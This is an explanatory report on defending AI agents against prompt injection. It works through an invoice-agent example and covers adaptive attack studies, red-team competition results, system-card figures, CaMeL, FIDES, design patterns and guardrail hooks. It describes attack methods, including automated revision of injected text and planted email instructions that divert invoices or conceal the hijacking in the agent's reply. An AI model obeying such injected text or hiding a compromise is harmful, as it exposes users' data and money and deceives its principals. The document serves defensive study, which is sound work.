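Training of this kind is probably the most useful probabilistic defence against the forwarding email, because the request plainly comes from a supplier, not the employee. It fails when the injected text is made to look like a higher-ranked message. It also doesn't help against the bank-account email, which contains no instruction for the model to rank.

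### Attackers who revise their text

Developers often test these defences against a fixed set of attacks. *AgentDojo* (2024), a popular test environment, gives an agent 70 tools and 97 realistic tasks, such as counting the day's appointments. It also has 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outsider, and places the attacker's instructions in the tool results. It combines these tasks and goals into 629 security tests. A developer can add a detector to the agent and measure how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it achieves the attacker's goal.

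A defence can learn to recognise a fixed attack text without getting any better at stopping other attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) addresses this weakness by having a language model revise the attack up to six times for each goal.

Nasr and colleagues had already shown how much difference revision makes. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included spotlighting, four injection classifiers, Data Sentinel, MELON and several methods based on training. Two of the 12 were designed against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The researchers chose an attack method to suit each defence. On AgentDojo it worked as follows:

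1. A language model proposes several versions of the injected text.
2. The researchers' software runs each version against the defended agent.
3. A second model scores how close each version came to success.
4. The software keeps the promising versions and gives them to the first model to improve.

The process could use up to 800 tries per scenario, and it succeeded in more than 90% of scenarios against most defences. The table gives the results for two models from 2025.

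| Defence | User tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Revised attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Median tries to first success (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Revised attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
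| PIGuard classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

Testing with only a fixed attack can make a model look safer than it is. Without any added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the revised attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Training-based defences had the same problem. The fixed attack had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the revised attack reached 96%.

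The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defences, because the fixed attack gets one try and the revised attack gets hundreds. The search also received the classifiers' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. But the median number of tries was low, and people did better than the software. In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, contestants as a group broke all 29 scenarios on which the researchers could compare them with the software, which broke 69%.

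Nasr and colleagues conclude that spotlighting and sandwiching offer no improvement over an undefended model. That seems right for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the result for GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting is noticeably lower, at 47% compared with 75%, though the researchers warn that the search varies a lot from run to run. The two classifiers that most reduced the fixed attack's success also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

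The study left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks couldn't have worked against them.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

A low success rate per attempt can hide a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past a check, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts does so is

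$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{50} \approx 0.92$$

or 92%. In real tests, attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios are immune and the rest have a 10% success rate per attempt. The average is still 5%, but 50 attempts would break only about half of the scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures that fit this pattern. Very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. With independent attempts, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

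This is reassuring about agents in general but less so for an individual company, which usually doesn't know whether its agent is one of the easy targets.

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition to test prompt injections against AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute was a sponsor, and staff from that institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several model developers helped write the report, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once.

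Each participant wrote text for one place in a simulated email, file or web page. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to carry out a specified harmful action, which software usually checked by examining its tool calls. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened, as judged by a model, so a hijacking that the agent openly reported counted as a failed attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

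Counting scenarios instead of attempts changes the order of the models little, but the failure rates are much higher. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks also continued at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so the participants hadn't run out of attacks that worked.

Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this length. But an agent could respond only once, so the competition didn't test attacks that develop over several exchanges.

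Developers now publish similar results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The next table shows results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September. "Probes" are an extra check that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. The Anthropic results are for models with extended thinking.

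| Source | Model | Test | Successful attempts | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan competitions | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan competitions | – | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Same, with safeguards | – | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
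| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, up to 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03%; 2.09% with probes | 23 of 40 scenarios; 15 with probes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Same | 0.56%; 0.18% with probes | 13 of 40 scenarios; 4 with probes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use, up to 200 attempts per scenario | 7.14%; 5.11% with probes | 7 of 14 scenarios; 8 with probes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Same | 0.54%; 0.25% with probes | 1 of 14 scenarios; 1 with probes |

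GPT-5.6 Sol's result was 20.0% on one collection of attacks and 27.0% on the other, so figures from different cards aren't comparable. The table therefore doesn't show that Astra is about four times as vulnerable as Opus 5.

The tests also differ in how far the attacker can adapt. The Gray Swan collections consist of attacks that people wrote during earlier competitions, so "15 attempts" means 15 attacks from a fixed set. In the coding test, Anthropic used an automated attacker on Opus 5 that had learned from earlier models. Only the computer-use attacker could optimise directly against the test cases. Anthropic had previously published results from a live bug bounty, in which people attack the latest model, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it released the card.

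Opus 5's coding result again shows that some scenarios are easier to break than others. Attackers broke 13 of the 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. They would have broken about 27 if every scenario had the same 0.56% success rate per attempt.

Even when no attack succeeds in a test, the true failure rate may be above zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the failure rate among similar ones could still be up to about 2.3%. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that no attack succeeded in a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode, but that a researcher later succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

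Some newer models have clearly become harder to hijack, but others have not. In Gray Swan's public tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Which of these models a company chooses would probably matter more than whether it adds a classifier.

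### Whether imperfect checks are worth having

Vendors generally accept that their checks will miss some attacks. Anthropic wrote in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* that prompt injection is "far from a solved problem". The argument for using imperfect checks is that they make attacks harder, especially in combination. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, checks incoming tool results with probes and outgoing actions with a classifier, so an attack has to get past both. Even Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

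Anthropic's test results partly support this. In its coding test, probes raised the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack on Opus 4.8 from about 14 to about 48. They helped much less in the computer-use test. The quality of the check also matters. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic's old safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

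PIGuard raised the median number of tries against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, but software can make 33 more tries quickly and cheaply, so the increase may not deter attackers. A real attacker may not be able to practise on the company's own agent, and repeated attempts could attract attention, but the attacker can practise on another model. In the Gray Swan study, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked on other models 44 to 81% of the time. An attacker can also send one email to many companies. If 100,000 agents read it and 0.2% follow its instructions, the attacker has hijacked 200 agents.

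Defenders also argue that checks work better in narrow, structured tasks, and some test results support this. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, whereas an attacker working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% figure to 57.1%. But Opus 5 failed in a larger share of coding scenarios than computer-use scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may resist attacks on coding agents better because those scenarios resemble their safety training.

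The argument is stronger for the check than for the model. Suppose the supplier mailbox receives 200 emails a day and one contains an injected instruction. The classifier from the earlier calculation would raise about three alarms, roughly one of them real, and an employee could easily review all three. The company can also list every recipient the agent needs and compare each account number with its own records, which would be impossible for an agent that does general research on the web.

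Those comparisons matter all the more because the published tests measure injected instructions, which the bank-account email doesn't contain.

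## Tracking the origin of content and limiting its effects

A check that looks for attacks fails when an attacker finds wording it misses. Some defences avoid this problem by establishing where content came from or by limiting what a stranger's content can make the agent do. Neither approach depends on the wording, so both can stop the forwarding email however the fraudster phrases it. The bank-account email is harder to stop.

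### Fingerprints and signatures on components

An agent loads a lot of text that its developer or user has chosen to trust, such as skills, instruction files and the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's reply to NIST, counts the suppliers of these components among an agent's possible attackers. In the open-source agent OpenClaw, for example, plugins run inside the program that routes the agent's messages and inherit all of that program's privileges.

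A harness can use a hash to detect changes to a component. For an MCP tool description it would work like this:

1. The user reads the description and approves the tool.
2. The harness stores a hash of the approved text.
3. In each later session, the harness hashes the description that the server sends and compares the two.
4. If they differ, the harness withholds the tool until the user has read the new version.

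A match proves that the text hasn't changed since the user approved it. The check stops a server that first sends a harmless description and later adds an instruction to read the user's mailbox. A match doesn't prove that the first version was harmless. With a remote server, the hash also covers only the description, so the operator can change the code behind it without changing the hash.

If the harness checks a signature instead, the publisher can release updates without asking every user to approve them again. But users have to trust the publisher to sign only safe versions and keep the signing key secret.

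Hashes are harder to use for instruction files such as AGENTS.md, because a project's contributors edit them often and each edit changes the hash. A signed history of changes, which common version-control systems can keep, is more practical. It shows whose key signed each edit, but not whether the edit includes a hostile sentence pasted from a web page.

MCP itself provides little of this. Li and colleagues write that the security provisions of MCP and a similar protocol for messages between agents mainly cover authentication and transport. These provisions can confirm which server the agent is connected to and protect messages in transit, but a hostile server can also authenticate and use a secure connection. It is unclear how many harnesses also hash or sign individual skills and tool descriptions.

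Vetted directories are better documented. According to the Frontier Model Forum, which cites Anthropic's reply to NIST, some developers send users to a directory of reviewed tools. Users and companies can still add tools from elsewhere and test them in a sandbox before giving them real data. A listing shows that a reviewer accepted one version at one time, so it is more useful with a hash identifying that version. But even a legitimate, carefully reviewed mail tool will deliver the forwarding email, because it is designed to deliver whatever people send.

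### Who wrote to the agent's memory

Agents that keep notes between sessions also read notes from earlier sessions. Suppose the forwarding email leads the invoice agent to save a note that it should copy all invoices to a "backup" address. The next day, the agent's context contains the note but not the email, so the request looks like the company's normal procedure.

A record of memory writes could store each note with the time, the session and a list of the content in the agent's context. This would show which emails could have influenced the note, though not which one did. The record would be most useful for cleanup, because once the company discovers the forwarding email, it could find and delete the notes that the agent wrote with that email in its context. Without the record, it would have to inspect every note by hand or clear the whole memory.

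In an SC Media article, McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session, and advises companies to log memory writes as security events. Logging alone doesn't keep the entry out of the next context. The harness also has to treat an entry as untrusted if untrusted content may have shaped it.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, proposed an early way to limit the effects of untrusted text. His design divides the agent's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

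The invoice agent would prepare its payment list as follows:

1. The controller gives the employee's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the morning's emails. The controller fetches them, stores them under the name `EMAILS`, and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to extract suppliers, amounts and account numbers from `EMAILS`.
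4. The controller inserts the actual emails into that request, runs the quarantined model, and stores its answer as `ROWS`.
5. The privileged model asks to send `ROWS` to the accounts department. The controller inserts the actual rows and sends the message.

Only the quarantined model reads the forwarding email. The email may corrupt the rows, but the quarantined model can't call the mail tool, and the model that can call it never reads the fraudster's request.

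The controller may show the privileged model an answer from the quarantined model only if it can verify that the answer is harmless, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories. Free text could contain another injection.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also trusts everything the user types, so an attacker may still succeed by persuading the user to paste in malicious text.

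Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the employee asks the agent to send this month's invoices to the company's auditor, whose address is in the morning's emails. The privileged model uses the quarantined model to find the address. But the fraudster's email contains an instruction to return the fraudster's address instead. The quarantined model follows it, and the controller sends the invoices there. The fraudster has changed where the invoices go without changing the privileged model's plan.

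### CaMeL and the source of each value

The DeepMind design, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python before the agent reads any email. For the auditor request, the program might be:

```
emails = get_emails("today")
address = quarantined_llm("Find the auditor's address", emails)
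invoices = get_invoices("this month")
send_email(to=address, attachments=invoices)
```

A custom interpreter runs this program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record its source and who may read it. Outsiders can write the contents of `emails`, so the interpreter marks that value as untrusted. It also marks `address` as untrusted because the program derived it from `emails`.

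Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Reading email is always allowed, but sending it is allowed only if the recipient's address is already on the company's list of trusted contacts. Otherwise the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee.

CaMeL therefore stops the forwarding email in two ways, neither of which depends on how the email is worded. If the employee asks only for a payment list, the program contains no step that forwards invoices, and the email can't add one. If the employee asks for the invoices to go to the auditor, the program contains a sending step, but the policy blocks it because the recipient's address came from an untrusted email.

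Someone still has to write and maintain these policies. Willison worries about asking ordinary users to do this, because he found cloud permission settings hard to master even after two decades in application security. The DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, also acknowledges the risk of approval fatigue.

Li and colleagues object more broadly that designs of this kind depend on defining in advance which sequences of actions are legitimate, and nobody knows how to do that fully for an agent that accepts any request. This matters little for the invoice agent, which does much the same job every morning, but it matters a lot for a general assistant.

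### Labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where values came from, but lets the agent change its plan as it learns more. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). Anything derived from both kinds is untrusted:

$$T \sqcup U = U$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for combining two labels into one that is at least as restrictive as either. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. Text derived from two documents may go only to people who could read both. If supplier A's invoice is open to A and the company, and supplier B's to B and the company, then a summary of both has the label

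$$\{A, \text{company}\} \cap \{B, \text{company}\} = \{\text{company}\}$$

Before each tool call, a policy engine can check these labels against two rules. An action with serious consequences must come from a trusted context and use trusted values. To protect confidentiality, a message may go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it. This second rule alone stops the forwarding email, because the fraudster isn't allowed to read other suppliers' invoices.

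The confidentiality rule can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent that answers a backlog of email. One message contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't cleared to see them. Once the agent has read both, the rule stops it from replying to Marco without approval, in case the reply includes the figures.

Labels alone would make most agents far less useful. Once an agent had read one supplier email, its whole context would be untrusted, and the integrity rule would block every later action with serious consequences. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in named variables, much as the dual-model design does. It hides only the data that would change the context's label, so the model can still read trusted fields.

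When the agent needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, which makes the context untrusted from then on. Or it can send a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. A policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source, because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. The attacker can still choose that bit, so the agent might create an unwanted calendar entry.

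The same labels could protect the agent's memory. In the formal model of Costa and colleagues, data that a tool writes to storage takes on the labels of everything that went into it. The note about the "backup" address would therefore still be labeled untrusted the next day. An integrity label can also list everyone who may have contributed to the data, giving a company the record of writers it needs when it cleans up.

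The guarantees of FIDES depend on correct labels, and on the assumption that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A hostile tool description would enter the context as trusted text, so hashes, signatures and vetting are still needed to guard against one. The labels also track only direct flows of data, so an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something.

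### A false account number with the right label

Neither design stops the bank-account email. The quarantined model extracts the fraudster's account number, the system correctly labels it untrusted, and the agent puts it in the payment list. The policy allows the message because the employee chose the recipient and the accounts department may read supplier invoices. It also has to allow untrusted text in the body, because the list consists of information from suppliers.

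The company could tighten the policy by refusing any account number from an outside email, but it would then reject every genuine invoice too. Better evidence of origin helps only a little. Costa and colleagues mention DMARC, which lets a mail server check whether an email comes from the domain in its sender address. It would catch a fraudster who forged a supplier's address, but not one who had registered a similar domain or taken over the supplier's mailbox.

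Tracking sources adds to the comparison with the company's supplier records, because a policy could require the account number to come from those records and allow only the amount to come from the email. For a known supplier, the payment would then go to the usual account whatever the email said.

Labels don't correct the model's own mistakes either. In one test, Costa and colleagues asked an agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment and changed the password without reading the payment's description, which was hidden because it was untrusted. The change broke no rule because amounts and dates counted as trusted.

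### Security results and their baselines

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the number of successful injections, excluding cases the benchmark misjudged, and the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The averages weight the four settings equally.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages | Average |
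|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent has the same policy checks. FIDES's completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables.

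Some failures would remain even with a perfect model. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The policy blocks the payment because the file is untrusted, as it should if the file might be hostile.

Zero successful injections is stronger evidence here than it would be for a classifier, because the policy engine's decisions don't depend on how an injection is worded. But the guarantee covers only actions that break the policy. In a few AgentDojo cases, an injection altered the text of a reply without making the agent do anything forbidden, and the researchers didn't count these as real successes.

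### Fewer approvals in the 2026 successor

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to designs like FIDES. An undefended agent completes more tasks because nothing stops it from acting alone, while real products usually ask a person before an action with serious consequences. They propose to measure how much an agent can finish with a limited number of interruptions:

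$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ human interventions each}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

TCR@0 is a task completion rate (TCR) that counts only the tasks an agent completes without help. Labels help on this measure because the agent needs approval only for actions that the policy doesn't automatically allow.

Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The model must also explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. The AgentDojo results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini.

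| Agent | Tasks completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels and policy checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

This baseline is reasonable for products that ask the user to approve each action, but less convincing for products that approve most actions automatically, as many coding agents now do inside a sandbox. The loss of completed tasks in the FIDES results is probably closer to what users of those products would notice.

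PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of content instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This reduces fatigue, but each decision then covers more actions. An employee who endorsed the forwarding email after reading only its covering note would also mark the fraudster's request as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of safer prompts to future work, and in their AgentDojo security results they assume that a person would refuse any malicious action.

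They also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Injections diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text. The invoice agent can't avoid untrusted text so completely.

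### Simpler patterns for narrower agents

Many agents don't need a full labelling system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent for a limited job. All six are meant to stop untrusted text that the agent has read from triggering an action with serious consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
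|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from preset actions and never sees their results | Nothing through outside data, though a hostile user may choose an unsuitable action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the values that go into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer for the attacker's own document |
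| Dual LLM | A model with no tools handles untrusted text | Change the text or values it returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that took place before the removal |

A fixed plan is weaker when its tools are more flexible. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Likewise, an email assistant with a fixed plan to send one reply could hide private information in that reply as invisible characters.

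Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with a task much like the invoice agent's, in which an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file misclassified as an invoice and included in the email, but the file can't affect any other file or change where the email goes. The attacker could get the same result by sending an ordinary invoice.

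The invoice agent needs more than a yes-or-no answer because its list contains amounts and account numbers. A schema for those fields would still block instructions, but it would not block the fraudster's account number. Even so, this approach probably gives such an agent the most protection for the effort of the six, because it needs no special interpreter and a developer could add it to existing software fairly easily.

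### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A simpler approach is to limit which abilities an agent has. Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content delivers the instruction and the outside channel carries the private data away.

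Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, extends this idea to other kinds of damage. According to SC Media's summary, the rule allows an agent at most two of three abilities, the third of which is making any change outside the agent, not only communicating. The rule therefore also covers an agent that deletes records or makes payments without leaking anything.

The invoice agent can easily do without one part of the trifecta, the ability to send data outside, because its mail tool only needs to reach the accounts department. Restricting the tool to that department stops the attack in the forwarding email but not the one in the bank-account email, which needs no outside channel.

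One objection is that the most useful agents need all three abilities. An assistant that answers customers has to read strangers' messages, look up their accounts and reply. The SC Media article calls the risk "the architectural cost of usefulness" and reports that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents too tightly.

This objection is strong against restricting an agent permanently but weaker against restricting it during one task, which labels can do. Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that reads a hostile bug report in a public repository and then opens a private one. Its context is then labeled both untrusted and private, so a policy stops it from posting publicly. If the agent works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, it can finish without interruption. The agent keeps all three abilities but needs a person's approval to combine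 them. The assistant that answers customers would benefit less, because almost every reply combines all three.

### Whether any product includes these designs

McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model design, naming Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI among others. This is still true of default settings, but Microsoft and GitHub now offer parts of FIDES as features that users can turn on.

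Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on May 20 that FIDES was available in Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers who build their own agents. FIDES includes labels, policy checks before tool calls, and a quarantined model. When a developer enables it, it hides untrusted tool results from the main model by default. Microsoft still describes it as experimental.

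GitHub's Copilot CLI is closer to a mainstream harness. According to Microsoft, it has experimental support for labels behind a setting called `FIDES_IFC`. The agent updates the label of its context after every tool result and applies built-in policies to selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server. The feature doesn't yet cover all tools or support other MCP servers.

GitHub's MCP server can supply the labels if the user adds an option to its configuration. It marks content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This is a practical starting point but rather coarse, because a private repository may well contain a bug report that an employee copied from a customer's email. The agent would then treat the customer's words as trusted.

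Missing labels are a more serious problem in Agent Framework. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public. An invoice agent with an unlabelled mail tool would accept the forwarding email as trusted text, even with every policy check switched on. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block many actions until developers had labelled every tool.

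An agent that uses tools from many suppliers needs all of them to provide labels that its harness can read. Microsoft has released experimental software that adds labels to other companies' MCP servers, and says it will work with the MCP community on a common proposal.

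## Proposals for a common way to attach checks to agents

A company that wants to combine labels, classifiers and its own supplier records needs somewhere in the agent's loop to use them. Most frameworks for building agents provide such places, under names such as hooks, callbacks, filters and guardrails. The frameworks differ in where they can pause the agent and which results they accept from a check, so a rule written for one usually won't run in another. Two groups each proposed a common interface within a week of each other in 2026, and both abbreviate theirs to ACS.

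### What the frameworks provide

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has input, output and tool guardrails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends input guardrails for blocking disallowed requests and output guardrails for checking or redacting the final reply. If either finds a problem, it triggers a "tripwire", an error that ends the run. Tool guardrails run before and after a tool call. According to Arcjet, a security vendor, they can allow the call, replace the call or its result with a message, or stop the run.

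To block the forwarding email, a developer could give the mail tool a tool guardrail that compares each recipient with a list. But OpenAI applies tool guardrails only to functions that the developer has defined. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts, the built-in tools for shell commands and computer use, or handoffs, in which one agent passes the task to another. If the invoice agent sent its mail through a hosted tool, the recipient check wouldn't run. Input guardrails run at the same time as the agent by default, so the model may already have started work when the tripwire goes off.

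Other frameworks provide different hooks. In LangChain, an open-source framework, callbacks run a developer's function when a model or tool call starts or ends. A callback can't return a verdict, so it has to raise an error to stop anything. A filter in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel wraps the call and can skip it or change the result. Anthropic's hooks for tool use can allow a call, deny it or ask the user.

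The table shows how much the answers vary even among a few documented mechanisms. It includes Mastra, another agent framework, described in *Tool approvals and permissions*, and an open-source memory checker, described in Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026). Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is a checking service from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Mechanism | Where it runs | Possible answers |
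|---|---|---|
| OpenAI input guardrail | On the user's request | Continue or end the run |
| OpenAI output guardrail | On the reply of the last agent in a workflow | Continue or end the run |
| OpenAI tool guardrail | Before and after a call to a developer's own function | Allow, replace with a message, or end the run |
| Mastra permission policy | Before a tool call | Allow, ask or deny |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Wherever the developer's code calls it | Allow or deny, or a confidence score for each filter |
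| OWASP Agent Memory Guard | On each read or write of the agent's memory | Allow, redact, quarantine or block |

Suppose the company wants every agent to send mail only to the accounts department. In the OpenAI toolkit, a developer writes a function that reads the call's arguments and returns one of three results. In LangChain, the function has to raise an error instead. Mastra's policies apply to a tool or a category of tools, so a policy can require approval for the mail tool, but the recipient check has to go somewhere else. The company ends up with several programs to test and keep consistent for the same rule.

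Rewriting doesn't help if the framework never reports the event. While building protection for several agent platforms, the security company Gen found that it could block an action on one platform but couldn't see the same action on another. Gen attributes this to the platform not reporting the action, rather than to missed detection. Gen then published its own proposed standard, AARTS, so it had an interest in making this argument, but OpenAI's tool guardrails have the same kind of gaps.

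### AWS's instructions for checking every input

AWS gives unusually specific advice on where checks belong. Its *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* lists five routes into an agent's context: user messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, retrieved content such as web pages, and memory reads. AWS recommends at least one validation control on each and warns that developers most often forget retrieved content. A company that checked only the employee's request would miss both fraudulent emails.

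AWS recommends its own Bedrock Guardrails for these checks. A developer configures a guardrail once and calls it over the network at each of these boundaries. This reduces the rewriting, since code in any framework can call a web service, but the developer still has to add the call in every framework and handle the result.

The service can return a simple decision or a confidence score that the application interprets. For prompt attacks, AWS recommends using the simple decision and blocking even low-confidence matches because the damage could be severe. When attacks are rare, though, most of the messages caught by a low threshold are legitimate. AWS warns that false positives lead teams to weaken or disable their guardrails, although this warning is about vaguely defined forbidden topics, not prompt attacks.

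AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* describes five maturity levels. At the third level, every input has a control, and at the fifth, false-positive and false-negative rates are primary metrics. AWS doesn't set a figure for either rate. Its tuning tool rewrites a guardrail's configuration until the guardrail reaches a "target accuracy" on examples the customer has labelled, and the customer chooses the target. An auditor could therefore use the guidance to find an input that has no control, but not to fail a control for being too inaccurate.

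### What MCP leaves to implementers

The Model Context Protocol is an obvious place for common rules on content because so many agents already receive tool results through it. Its November 2025 revision required servers to sanitise their tool outputs and recommended that clients validate results before passing them to the model, but it defined neither term. This is a particular problem for a mail server, which would be tampering with the user's mail if it removed the sentence about forwarding invoices. If it left the sentence in, it is unclear what it would have sanitised.

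The next revision, dated July 28, 2026, focused on other matters. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog lists a stateless core, stronger authorisation, new routing and a formal framework for extensions among its main changes. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities. A server that needs to keep state between calls issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary tool argument. These changes probably make it easier for a program to inspect requests one at a time, but they don't specify what it should look for.

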